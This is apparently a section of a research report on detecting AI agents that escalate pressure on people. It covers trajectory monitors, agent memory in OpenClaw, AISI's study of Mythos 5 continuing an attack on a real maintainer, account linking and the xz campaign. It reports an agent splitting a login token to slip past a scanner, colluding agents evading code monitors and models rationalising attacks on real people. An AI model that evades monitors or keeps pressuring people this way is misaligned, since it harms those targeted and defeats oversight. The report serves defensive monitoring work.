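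Even the better monitor often raised its first flag at the wrong time. On split-up tasks, that flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the point when the harm was complete in only 43% of harmful cases, compared with 33% for the monitor that read one message. Most of the badly timed flags came too early. In Dana's case, an early flag might mark the fair offer of a human review.

Dhodapkar and Pishori also tested a third monitor, which kept a running record of the most sensitive data the agent had read and the most powerful tool it had used. It caught 94.7% of violations with 11.8% false alarms, but it had a large advantage because the rules behind that record also supplied most of the labels for the test. In the fairer comparison in the table, two extra catches came with three extra false alarms.

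Giving the model the full log had mixed results for Azarafrooz too. It found five of the 12 attacks in the harder set where no session looked bad by itself. But it missed six attacks that the session-by-session model caught, apparently because a few bad sessions got lost among many normal ones. The model did better when it read only a selection of up to 50 of the most suspicious messages, catching 19 of 26 attacks with three false alarms in 28. These are small numbers from one author and one family of models, so the ranking of these methods could easily change.

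*StepSafe* (2026) reports that two other monitors that judge whole runs let the fewest attacks through, but did so by flagging almost everything, including most of the safe runs. Monitors that worked step by step struck a better balance between catching attacks and leaving safe runs unflagged.

Developers are starting to monitor an agent's history as well as its individual actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which a scanner blocked an internal agent's login token. The agent split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the complete token never passed through the scanner. OpenAI concluded that checking individual actions "no longer suffices" and built a monitor for the entire run. In replays of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions,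 but OpenAI gives no figures and doesn't separate the monitor's effect from that of the other changes.

A monitor that remembers earlier actions may still miss harm when several agents work together. In *ORBIT*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested agents that tried to slip vulnerabilities into code. A monitor that judged each action separately cut a lone agent's success rate from 72% to 12%, but two colluding agents succeeded 30% of the time with or without it. The pair succeeded 34% of the time against a monitor that remembered earlier actions, probably because it still judged one action at a time and each action looked harmless.

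Tracking a specific build-up seems more promising. Xu cites work by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland (2026) on an agent that spread an attack over several pull requests. Adding a tracker that followed suspicious links from one request to the next cut the share of gradual attacks that went undetected from 93% to 47%. The tracker also detected these attacks substantially better than monitors that had only received more history.

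## How memory of past rejections can drive escalation

An agent can treat its seventh refusal differently from its first only if there is a record of the earlier ones. A language model doesn't keep this record by itself. It works from the text in its context window, the limited amount it can read at one time, and starts each session with whatever text the surrounding software loads. That text can include persistent memory, which is stored text that an agent carries from one session to the next. The wording of this memory may affect whether the agent drops a request, repeats it or looks for a harsher way to make it.

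### What an agent carries forward

The simplest form of memory is a file that the software loads at the start of every session. A searchable store can hold far more, and the agent searches it by keyword or by similarity of meaning. Long runs also need compaction, in which a summary replaces a transcript that has outgrown the context window. The agent then works from the summary and no longer sees the original messages.

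An agent's public posts can also serve as memory, even if nobody planned it. An agent that reopens its closed pull request finds its old arguments and the maintainer's answers. The instructions that later agents picked up in the AISI test worked this way. Thubron reports in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* that Mythos 5 also posted public offers to cooperate with other agents taking the test. MJ Rathbun's published log, which included a plan for continuing the dispute, could have worked the same way, though there is no evidence that the agent ever reread it. These public records remain even if an operator deletes the agent's private notes.

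### One refusal in OpenClaw

OpenClaw, the program that ran MJ Rathbun, keeps its memory in plain text files. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, daily notes hold the running details of the agent's work, and a file called MEMORY.md holds lasting facts and decisions. A copy of OpenClaw's *Memory* saved in March 2026 describes the same two layers, so the basic layout was probably similar at the time of the Matplotlib case, though other parts of the design are newer.

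Suppose Dana's agent runs on the current version. On day 1, she closes its pull request and explains why in a comment.

The agent reads her comment, which is now in its context window. It may write a note straight away. If it doesn't and the conversation grows long, OpenClaw prompts it to save anything important before compaction. The model chooses the words, and either of these notes would be accurate:

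- "Closed. The project takes only changes that a human contributor can explain."
- "Dana closed the faster version without running the benchmark."

The note goes into that day's file. A scheduled background process, which OpenClaw calls dreaming, later scores these notes and copies some into MEMORY.md. To be copied, a note has to pass several thresholds, including one for how often the agent has recalled it. This process was optional in May 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Sessions and memory*, and is now on by default.

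When a new session starts, OpenClaw loads MEMORY.md. After a reset, it also loads the notes from that day and the day before. The agent has to search for anything older, and a search for Dana's name or her library would probably find the note. The model then writes its next message with the note and its goal in its context. If only the second note survived, the agent would be much less likely to offer a human review, because that note leaves out the objection a review would address.

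An agent can also act without seeing a refusal that is saved on disk. If MEMORY.md grows too large, OpenClaw loads a shortened copy. If its automatic recall of project notes takes longer than one second, the agent continues without them.

Only material from the agent or its owner can enter MEMORY.md through dreaming, which is a sensible defence against strangers planting instructions. But Dana is also a stranger, so depending on how OpenClaw classifies a note based on her comment, the long-term file could keep the agent's description of her and leave out what she wrote.

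### Four routes from a stored refusal to stronger pressure

Shortening a summary removes qualifications, and can easily remove the reason for a refusal. "The project needs a human who can explain the change" might become "the project rejects agent work" and then "Dana blocks agents". The last version turns a policy that applies to everyone into a grievance against one person, and an agent relying on it would more naturally write about Dana's character than offer to meet the policy.

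The agent's own summary in the AISI incident contained a comparable distortion. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated the incident for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the summary called real people "personas" and described a maintainer who used an AI coding tool as an AI agent himself. The mistake was about who the people were and involved no grievance, but the agent's later work started from it.

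Retrieval can bring an old conflict into a new request. An agent might return to Dana's project six months later with an unrelated bug fix, search for her name, and retrieve the argument about the faster function. Search ranks notes by how well they match the query, regardless of whether the dispute is over. According to *OpenClaw Memory System Research*, an analysis of the program's code from around March 2026, the contents of MEMORY.md never decay. Frequent recall also helps a note qualify for that file, so every return to Dana's project could make the note about the old argument more likely to become permanent. OpenClaw rejects copied paragraphs when it saves notes before compaction, but it doesn't catch paraphrases, so one argument can end up in several notes.

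An agent may escalate without any hostility, just by working down a list of options. Agents keep lists of what they have tried so they don't waste time repeating a failed method, and this is good practice when fixing a bug. A similar list of an agent's dealings with Dana might show that she refused a request, refused the offer of a test, and didn't answer a reminder. Agents, like people, often try the mild options first. Once those fail, the remaining options are the ones that put more pressure on her, such as taking the matter to her users.

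The summary from the AISI incident had this structure. It recorded failed attempts and ranked the next steps, including a more direct approach to the maintainer if the earlier one got no response. But the agent was already carrying out an attack, so the summary doesn't show a fair request turning into an unfair one.

A goal can also remain unfinished after every refusal. If the operator told the agent to get the change merged, Dana's "no" leaves the task incomplete. OpenClaw supports scheduled tasks and lets an agent create standing intents, which are stored intentions that wait for a particular event. Either could send the agent back to Dana long after the conversation ended. An unfinished goal alone predicts only persistence, perhaps the same question every Monday. It becomes more dangerous when the agent also has a list of failed tactics, because the agent then has a reason to try again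 but has ruled out what it tried before.

### Why less memory is not always safer

Memory also lets an agent respect a refusal after the session ends. An agent that forgets "Do not contact Dana again about this" overnight may keep making the same polite first request indefinitely, much as Jules kept sending spf13 the same fixes. The pressure on Dana builds even though the requests don't escalate, and she might find them just as exhausting as escalating ones.

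The competing explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | What the interaction history should look like | What should happen if the operator clears the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Memory drives escalation | Tactics change after each rejection, and the pressure rises across sessions | The agent goes back to its mildest request |
| Memory restrains the agent | Requests stop once the agent has recorded a clear refusal | The requests start again |
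| The model or its standing instructions drive escalation | Pressure can rise within one session, after a single rejection | Little changes |

More than one of these could be true of the same agent. The test in the last column is also imperfect, because after the notes are cleared the agent can still read about its past rejections in the public thread.

The Matplotlib case fits the last row best, because after a single refusal the agent had no stored history of conflict with Shambaugh to retrieve. Its personality file is a more plausible influence, although that file is also stored text.

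### What happened when AISI edited the summary

Järviniemi and colleagues tested how the contents of a summary affect what an agent does. They ran the standard compaction process on the record of the July incident up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. In every version, they replaced misleading terms such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then made up to 16 further edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and that the agent was on the real internet. Some edits stated this outright, while others removed details that Mythos 5 had cited as evidence that the maintainer was simulated.

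The researchers used each edited summary in two ways. They let the model continue its task for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the results of its commands so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked it questions, such as whether attacking the maintainer would harm a real person. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of editing, from no edits to 16, and counted a run as a continued attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared a harmful action against the maintainer.

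After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But it kept attacking, even with all 16 edits in place, in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" that also ordered it to undo its earlier actions, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

The facts changed the model's answers but not its behaviour, while a prominent order stopped the model in most runs. Information about scope can't fully explain the difference, because one of the 16 edits already stated that the maintainers were not authorised targets. The difference may have arisen because the edited summary still contained the ranked plan for approaching the maintainer, so Mythos 5 read reasons not to attack alongside a plan for attacking. The experiment didn't include a version without the plan, so this is only a guess.

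Järviniemi and colleagues instead favour an explanation they call motivated reasoning. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave about whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 supported the view that he was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish a task, but they had no access to the training process and describe their evidence as relatively indirect.

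The gap between answers and actions also appeared in Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5.5 did not attack, though it also showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment test. The size of the gap depended on the question, and when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Across ten models, including some older ones but not GPT-6 Astra, the attack continued in 42% of runs. The models that stopped typically did not undo their earlier actions against the maintainer.

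This is strong evidence that correcting the facts in an agent's memory may not stop a plan that is already under way. It also means an operator can't tell whether an agent will respect Dana's refusal by asking whether the agent remembers it.

The experiment is much weaker evidence that memory of a rejection starts an escalation. The maintainer had not yet refused the code when the runs began. Every run used a summary, so no run tested an agent without memory. The task was hacking, with the developers' cyber classifiers off, which is very different from asking Dana to merge a faster function.

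### Starting from a record of failure

The same investigation included a broader test with 100 simulated hacking scenarios, each of which began with a summary of failed attempts. One summary covers more than 19 hours of work and includes a long numbered list of methods, none of which had given the agent any access. The researchers measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When a model didn't try, they looked in its written reasoning for why.

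| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
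| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

An agent's reason for stopping matters when its memory keeps a list of failed tactics. If it stops only because one method is blocked, a note about the obstacle will lead it to look for another method, whereas a note that the target is off limits rules out the other methods too. So GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, at least on this point.

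The rates don't show that remembered failure caused the attacks, because the researchers had no matching scenarios that began without it. They also warn that the newer Anthropic models often recognised the scenarios as alignment tests and may have behaved better for that reason. GPT-6 Astra's 32%, however, may overstate what it would do to real people, because in 89% of its runs it wrote in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated.

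### Answers that drifted during a run

Behavioural drift is a gradual change in how an agent acts or answers during a long run that no new instruction explains. Järviniemi and colleagues looked for it in the 25 runs where Mythos 5 attacked despite all 16 edits. After each turn, they asked the model about the maintainer. As the attack went on, the model said more often that the maintainer was simulated and that attacking would help with its task. Its answers also contained more bad arguments over time.

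New evidence is an unlikely explanation. The researchers had Opus 5 read the results of the agent's commands, without the agent's reasoning, and judge whether those results linked the maintainer to the exercise. It found evidence against a link in 18 runs, no evidence either way in six, and evidence for a link in one. Opus 5 is another Anthropic model and could share some of Mythos 5's errors, but a shared bias towards seeing a link would have increased the number of runs in which it found evidence for one.

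In about 2% of its answers to a separate set of questions, Mythos 5 treated an issue or pull request that it had posted itself as evidence that the maintainer was part of the exercise. This shows that an agent's own public posts can mislead it. Dana's agent could similarly find its own forum post six months later and take it as a sign that her users were angry.

If agents drift in the same way after a refusal, an agent's description of Dana could become more hostile even if Dana does nothing. The AISI runs don't test this, because they were about whether a person was real, not whether that person was being unfair.

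### Storing a refusal so that the agent acts on it

OpenClaw recommends a fuller format for notes that affect later actions. Such a note should make clear when it applies, when it expires, what the agent should avoid, and whose authority it rests on. For Dana, it might be:

> Dana refused this change on days 1 and 2 because the project accepts only changes that a human contributor can explain. Do not raise it with her again, here or anywhere else, unless she invites a new request.

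The note keeps her reason, so a later summary is less likely to contain an invented one. It also covers every channel, so the agent can't treat a forum post as an untried option. OpenClaw gives no test results for the format. AISI's edited summaries offer some indirect support, because the explicit order worked far better than the facts alone, though not every time.

Timing probably matters too. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) describes Anthropic's replays of the incident. In those replays, a warning in the agent's notes before the attack cut the share of runs that began an attack from 83% to 13%, but explicit evidence inserted during an attack raised the share that stopped only from 2% to 5%. An agent should therefore record a refusal as soon as it happens, before it plans its next move.

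The agent's software should also close the goal after a refusal. If Dana's refusal goes into MEMORY.md while a scheduled task still reads "get the faster version merged", the agent will start each session with two conflicting instructions. OpenClaw can cancel standing intents, but a person or a rule has to trigger the cancellation when someone refuses. This remedy follows from the unfinished-goal route and the plan left in AISI's summaries, but neither tests it.

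Deleting old conflicts would keep the agent from retrieving them, but it could also remove information the agent needs. If the operator deletes everything about Dana, the agent loses the record of the refusal and may send her the same pull request again. It is better to delete the agent's commentary on her and keep the refusal, its reason and a link to her original comment, so that the agent can check her words instead of relying on a summary.

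Even a perfect note works only if the model follows it, and OpenClaw warns that memory "does not enforce policy". For hard limits, its documentation points to approval settings and sandboxing, which restricts what an agent can reach. An operator could keep a do-not-contact list outside the model and have the software check it before sending any message. On the channels it covers, this check doesn't rely on the agent's judgement. But blocking Dana's e-mail address won't stop a comment from a second GitHub account or a post on her project's forum, unless the software can detect that the same agent is trying to reach her.

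## Joining actions across accounts and platforms

The agent sent Dana five messages through GitHub, the project's forum and e-mail. To see the escalation, someone has to put all five in one list, which means deciding that the GitHub account, forum account and e-mail address belong to the same sender. Identity linking means estimating whether actions from different accounts or services come from the same agent or operator. It is usually an estimate because outsiders rarely see who is behind an account.

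### Why an account is not an agent

Grouping messages by account can produce a misleading history, because one agent may hold several accounts and several agents may share one. Both happened in AISI's test. Grouping by account would have hidden that one agent was vouching for itself, and would have attributed the work of several agents to one. In ordinary use, too, some coding services open pull requests for many customers under one bot account, and a developer may let an agent post from a personal account, so a rude reply could come from the developer or the agent.

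Knowing which model produced an action helps even less in identifying the agent behind it. Thousands of unrelated agents can run on the same model, and an agent can also change models. MJ Rathbun's operator, for example, switched the agent between models from several companies.

Whether to group actions by agent or by operator also depends on who is asking. Dana wants to know whether one party is behind the messages, so she counts two agents with the same operator as one party. An operator trying to find out which of its agents misbehaved needs to track each agent separately.

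### Declarations, identifiers and keys

The simplest evidence is a statement in an account's profile disclosing that the account is automated and who runs it. These statements often disclose the automation but not the operator. Matplotlib's maintainers knew that MJ Rathbun was an AI agent, but Shambaugh described it as "of unknown ownership", as quoted in Open Source For You's *GitHub Machine Accounts In Spotlight After AI Agent Shames Project Maintainer*.

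*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes an agent identifier, a label attached to an agent's outputs that could connect an action to the agent, its user, its developer and the company that deployed it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that a platform could use such an ID to restrict only the agent causing harm. If Dana's agent had carried the same ID on all three channels, its messages could have been joined simply by sorting them by ID.

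Existing credentials are weaker substitutes. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) points out that the tokens programs use to log in to a service belong to a user or a device, not to a particular AI system. IP addresses can help after an incident but may not reliably identify one agent.

A proposed ID helps only where operators attach it and platforms check it, and someone could steal it. *IDs for AI Systems* also proposes a separate ID for each instance, or running copy, of a system, so an agent that restarts every Monday could get a new ID each week. The proposal does allow an ID to record relationships to other instances, which would matter a lot for detecting escalation.

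Signing keys are another strong source of evidence. A contributor can sign a code change with a secret key, and anyone can then check the signature. If two accounts sign with the same key, either one party controls both or somebody has copied the key. This is much better evidence than the name and e-mail address on the change, because the author can type anything there. But many contributors never sign their changes, so a missing signature is weak evidence either way.

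### Traces left by behaviour

Without a declaration or a key, a monitor has to compare what the accounts do.

Activity times can help link accounts run by people, because people sleep, but they may be less useful for agents. MJ Rathbun worked around the clock, so its hours would match those of any other agent that never stops. Scheduled jobs can leave a more specific pattern, such as two accounts that both act seven minutes past every hour, but unrelated operators who kept the same default settings would produce that pattern too.

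A shared link is strong evidence of a connection if few people know about the page. MJ Rathbun's comment on GitHub linked to the attack on Shambaugh and claimed to have written it, which tied the account directly to the website. A link becomes weaker evidence as it spreads. Once the dispute became famous, other people were posting the same address, so a monitor has to check how rare the link was when each account posted it.

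Several new accounts supporting the same contested request may also suggest coordination, especially if they have never done anything else. In Dana's case, though, the day 8 forum post invited her users to comment, and some of them might register an account just to do so. They would be real people giving their own opinions, so the agent's history should include the invitation but not their comments.

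### Why style may identify only the model

Language models produce recognisably different text. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) cites an experiment in which a classifier told five chat systems apart with 97.1% accuracy, where guessing would give 20%. A simpler program that used only words and word pairs reached 85.5%, and formatting marks alone gave 73.1%. Code also differs between models. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) cites earlier work that identified which of five models had written a piece of code 95.4% of the time.

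These numbers are impressive, but they don't measure what Dana wants to know. If three in ten of the other agents on GitHub run on the same model as hers, roughly three in ten will match its style, whoever runs them. The reverse error is also possible, because an agent may look like a new author after its operator changes its model.

Even identifying the model can be hard when the candidates belong to the same family. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), a classifier that combined several kinds of cues told the 8B and 14B Qwen models apart only 61.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right 82.5% of the time with Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.

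An agent's instructions might give it a distinctive writing style. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) notes that attribution is sensitive to the prompt and generation settings, and a personality file like MJ Rathbun's is part of the prompt. Such a style could help distinguish two agents that run on the same model. But one agent could also write differently on GitHub and in e-mail if its software gives it different instructions for each.

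An agent's messages are unlikely to retain its operator's writing style. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that classifiers had difficulty predicting people's personal traits from text they had written with AI help. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) proposes measuring this loss by training a program to recognise authors from their own messages, having an AI assistant rewrite other messages by the same authors, and counting how many percentage points of accuracy the program loses on the rewritten messages. Messages that an agent writes entirely by itself contain even less of the operator's style.

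### Adding up the evidence

A rare link, a similar style and similar hours are each inconclusive. In 1969 Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published a way to combine such clues when deciding whether two records describe the same person. According to *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), they formalised earlier work by Newcombe and colleagues. The method needs two numbers for each trait:

- m is the probability that the trait matches if the two accounts have the same controller.
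- u is the probability that it matches if they don't.

A matching trait adds log₂(m/u) to the total, and a mismatch adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. The total is in bits, and each extra bit doubles the odds that the accounts belong together. *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, the guide to Splink, the UK Ministry of Justice's free record-linking program, describes m as largely a measure of data quality and u as a measure of coincidence.

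Suppose a monitor compares the account that opened Dana's pull request with an account on another service. The values below are invented for illustration.

| Trait | m | u | Bits if it matches | Bits if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare shared link | 0.6 | 0.001 | +9.2 | −1.3 |
| Writing style | 0.9 | 0.3 | +1.6 | −2.8 |
| Activity hours | 0.8 | 0.1 | +3.0 | −2.2 |

If all three match, the total is about 13.8 bits, which multiplies the odds by 600 × 3 × 8 = 14,400. That sounds decisive. But the calculation has to start from the odds before anyone looked at the traits, and if the other service has about 100,000 accounts, of which one is the agent's, those odds are about 1 in 100,000:

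(1/100,000) × 14,400 = 0.144

Odds of 0.144 to 1 are a probability of about 13%.

An unrelated account matches on all three traits with probability 0.001 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 in 100,000, so the service should contain about three unrelated accounts that match perfectly. The agent's real second account matches on all three only 43% of the time, so a perfect match is much more likely to be an unrelated account.

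The best remedy is usually to search a smaller group. Data in Government (2022), a British government blog, describes how record-linking software does this through blocking, which limits the pairs of records it compares. If the monitor looks only at accounts that commented under Dana's closed request, the starting odds might be 1 in 100, and multiplying them by the same 14,400 would give a probability above 99%.

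That calculation is too optimistic because u has to be estimated from the accounts in the smaller group. People in one thread often post the same link. If one in ten unrelated commenters shared it, the link's ratio falls from 600 to 6 and the probability drops to about 59%.

Like the earlier calculation with flagged messages, the method assumes that the clues are independent, which is probably often false for agents. Two strangers who install the same software may get the same default model and schedule, so their accounts match in both style and hours. If unrelated accounts that match in style also match in hours 30% of the time, instead of 10%, the probability in the original search falls from 13% to under 5%.

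*Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) describes Fellegi and Sunter's rule, which sets two thresholds. The rule classifies pairs above the higher threshold as links and pairs below the lower one as non-links, and sends the rest to a person for review. For fixed error rates, it keeps the number of reviewed pairs as small as possible. A 13% match might deserve a look if the messages are serious, but it shouldn't count as a link.

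### How a wrong link changes the history

If Dana's monitor misses the links, the GitHub thread looks harmless by itself, the forum post looks like a user asking for others' views, and the e-mail seems to come from someone with no earlier contact with Dana. The monitor can't detect the escalation because it doesn't connect the harshest message to the refusals that came before it.

Now suppose the agent stopped on day 5, an ordinary user who wanted the faster version wrote the forum post, and a journalist interested in AI contributions sent the e-mail. The words and dates could be the same. If the monitor joins the three accounts, it will report the reasonable actions of three parties as one agent's campaign against Dana.

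False links probably create the appearance of escalation rather than just adding random noise. Disputes attract outsiders after they have become heated, so the messages that a monitor wrongly attributes to an agent will tend to be later and angrier than the agent's own.

Errors can also spread through groups of accounts. *An Army of Me* (Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues, 2017), a study of people who controlled several accounts, put an account in a group if it matched at least one other account there. This is a natural rule, but a single false match can merge two groups, putting everything written from their accounts into one history.

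A monitor should therefore store the probability of a link with each event instead of permanently merging accounts. If the alarm about Dana's agent depends entirely on an e-mail that has a 13% chance of having been sent by the agent, the accusation has at most a 13% chance of being right, however hostile the e-mail is.

### The xz campaign

The best-known human precedent is the attack on xz between 2021 and 2024. xz is a file-compression library on many Linux systems, and Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) lists the public messages in order.

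| Date | Name on the account | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Jia Tan | Sent a small, harmless patch, the first of many |
| Late April 2022 | Jigar Kumar | Complained that patches sat on the mailing list for years |
| 19 May 2022 | Dennis Ens | Asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version |
| 7 June 2022 | Jigar Kumar | Wrote that Collin had lost interest and that progress needed a new maintainer |
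| 14 June 2022 | Jigar Kumar | Accused Collin of choking the project and asked why he was waiting to hand over |
| 21 June 2022 | Dennis Ens | Mentioned Collin's mental health and suggested that he give up one version |
| 22 June 2022 | Jigar Kumar | Asked why Jia Tan couldn't commit the change directly |

Collin had brought up his mental health on 8 June while explaining why he was slow. On 29 June he replied that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already", and by the end of the year the Jia Tan account could add code without his approval. In February 2024 it added a hidden backdoor that could let an attacker run commands on affected machines without logging in. An account named Hans Jansen then asked the Linux distribution Debian to adopt the new version, and two more unfamiliar accounts backed the request within about a day. The engineer Andres Freund found the backdoor, which became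 public on 29 March.

People often tell this as the story of one attacker with a cast of puppets. That is probably right, but the evidence for the links varies:

| Claimed link | How strong it is |
|---|---|
| The Jia Tan account that won Collin's trust also added the backdoor | Established by the project's records |
| One person used the Jia Tan account throughout | Unknown |
| Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens worked with Jia Tan | Suspected |
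| Hans Jansen worked with Jia Tan | Suspected. The account supplied code that the backdoor later used, then promoted the infected version. |
| The accounts that supported Jansen at Debian belonged to the campaign | Suspected, mainly from their timing and addresses |

The Jia Tan account may have had more than one user. Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident* notes that the account's malicious commits were made at hours that didn't fit its earlier work. That could mean a second person or a team was using the account, or that its usual user was in a rush.

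Securelist notes that Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens made similar spelling and grammar mistakes and used free e-mail addresses built from a name and a number. These clues are weak evidence that the same person was behind both accounts, because plenty of real people have such addresses and many writers on an international mailing list make similar mistakes in English. Cox cites a better clue from the security journalist Brian Krebs, who observed that many of the addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in data breaches. This is evidence that the identities were invented, but it doesn't show that the same person invented all of them.

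Cox concludes that the helpers were likely fakes created to push Collin into sharing control. Securelist leaves open the possibility that Jia Tan earned the role honestly, that others manipulated Jia Tan in 2024, and that the two complainers turned up by coincidence. The coincidence seems hard to believe now, largely because everyone knows about the backdoor. An investigator with the same clues in June 2022 would not have known about it, and would have started from much lower odds of an infiltration, since impatient users of a slow project are much more common than multi-year infiltrations.

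In Cox's timeline, all the pressure on Collin in the summer of 2022 came from accounts that appeared to have nothing to gain. The Jia Tan account had the most to gain but applied no pressure, so a monitor that followed only that account would have seen a patient, productive contributor.

Some of the escalation was visible without linking accounts. By Securelist's count, Jigar Kumar sent six e-mails, which went from regret about the release schedule to attacks on the maintainer. A monitor could also have grouped messages by recipient and demand, collecting every message that urged Collin to hand over the project, regardless of sender. That would have shown how much pressure he was under without accusing anyone of running several accounts, but not whether the pressure came from a coordinated campaign or from separate annoyed users.

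### How well linking works on real accounts

Researchers use "sockpuppet" to mean an account controlled by someone who has at least one other account. Kumar and colleagues studied sockpuppets in nine online communities with 2.9 million users. They used private data to identify 3,656 of them, looking for accounts that had at least three times posted from the same IP address, in the same discussion and within 15 minutes of each other.

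They then tested whether a classifier could find the sockpuppets without the IP addresses. It recognised a single account as a sockpuppet with an AUC of 0.68. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a true case above a false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier was much better at finding the partner of a known sockpuppet, with an AUC of 0.91, or 0.86 using activity alone.

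The result for pairs is encouraging because a monitor often starts from one known account. But the researchers defined sockpuppets as accounts that post in the same discussions at nearly the same time, and their activity measures included how many discussions two accounts shared, so the result partly follows from the definition. Each test also had only two candidates, which is much easier than finding a match at starting odds of 1 in 100,000.

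Using multiple accounts doesn't prove deceit either. Kumar and colleagues found nearly identical display names in 403 of the groups, which suggests that the owners weren't hiding anything. The names differed substantially in another 947 groups.

Matching accounts by writing style is harder on Wikipedia. Editors argue suspected cases of one person using several accounts before an administrator, and *Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia* (2013) warns that comparing style and behaviour by hand leaves a lot of room for error. In *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, Raszewski and De Kock (2025) trained a program on the short edit notes of one account in each case, then used it to pick out notes by the same person's other accounts. It found 71% of those notes, and 69% of the notes it picked were correct.

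About a third of the notes in the test came from sockpuppets. The figures imply that the program wrongly flagged roughly one ordinary note in six, so nearly all its flags would be wrong among editors in general, where sockpuppets are much rarer. Raszewski and De Kock say the program can't replace human investigations, and they did not test it on AI-written text.

Modern language models can link accounts by what people reveal as well as how they write. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which models extract clues such as interests and work history, search for candidates and reason about the best ones. When 99% of its claimed matches had to be correct, the system linked 45.1% of accounts on the forum Hacker News to the right LinkedIn profile. Across film communities on Reddit, it found only 2.8% of the true matches at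 the same standard. Most of the tests assumed that every account had a match. An agent has no home town or career to mention, but an unusual goal or a repeated grievance might help link its accounts.

The largest study on GitHub is about stars, which users give to repositories they like and which some projects buy. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched 326 million stars for two patterns. One was accounts that gave a single star and did almost nothing else. The other was groups of at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories in which each repository received at least 25 stars from the group within 30 days. The search flagged about 6.0 million stars, and further filtering left 18,617 repositories with suspected fake star campaigns.

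The method found 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts in a known malware network. He and colleagues could not measure false alarms directly, so they checked how many of the flagged repositories and accounts had since disappeared from GitHub. About 90% of the repositories in suspected campaigns were gone, compared with 5% of a random sample. For accounts, the figures were 57% and 3.5%. This is good evidence that most of the flagged repositories really were suspicious, but weaker evidence for the accounts.

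The method works because sellers of stars have to act in bulk, but a campaign against one maintainer needs few accounts. The AISI agent needed one extra account to make Demir doubt himself, and the suspected xz campaign used two to pressure Collin in 2022. A detector that requires 50 accounts and 10 repositories would have missed both.

He and colleagues also warn that their patterns alone can't justify punishing an account. They say justifying it usually takes private information such as IP addresses, which GitHub can see but a maintainer can't, and privacy limits how much of it a platform can share.

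## Telling fair persistence from rising pressure

A complete interaction history doesn't prove that anyone applied pressure, because a good contributor's history can also show a refusal followed by several more messages. Many open-source projects rely on such contributors, and the projects' contributor guides describe the repeated contact that maintainers want. Those guides give a monitor a better baseline than a general sense of politeness.

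### What projects invite

Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, send proposed changes called patches to public mailing lists. Few patches are good enough the first time, according to the kernel documentation's *Followthrough*. Reviewers comment, and the author sends a revised patch with a version number in the subject line. *The List is the Process* (2019) calls this cycle a fundamental part of kernel development. Contributors usually send new versions in response to feedback. *Beyond Crash-to-Patch* (2026) looked at 1,099 kernel bugs whose fixes went through several versions and found that only 21.7% of the revisions came without reviewer feedback.

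Projects also expect reminders, because silence is common. In a sample of kernel mailing-list threads from 2024, *Learning From Developers* (2026) found that 53.2% of patches got no review. *Submitting patches*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, tells contributors to expect comments within two to three weeks and to wait "for a minimum of one week before resubmitting or pinging reviewers". After a couple of weeks, they may resend an unchanged patch marked RESEND. At LLVM, a large collection of compiler tools, "the common courtesy ping rate is one week". An author with an urgent patch can send a reminder every couple of days, but has to explain the urgency.

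These norms vary even within one project. In the Linux Foundation's *role of a linux kernel maintainer*, one maintainer welcomes questions about a patch's status after a few weeks. The guide for the kernel's networking code used to warn that such questions were a good way to get a patch ignored, until Kicinski (2023) rewrote that passage. A monitor should use the rules of the project it is watching and check them for changes now and then.

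Some projects also offer an appeal. Kernel contributors who believe a decision is wrong can take it to a "higher power", usually the senior developer Andrew Morton, but only after trying everything else. An LLVM developer quoted in *How to get a review for a patch* (2019) advised a contributor to send a reminder after a week and to go to the main developers' list after another week of silence. The developer called this "escalating", so a monitor that searched for hostile-sounding words might flag a contributor who was following this advice.

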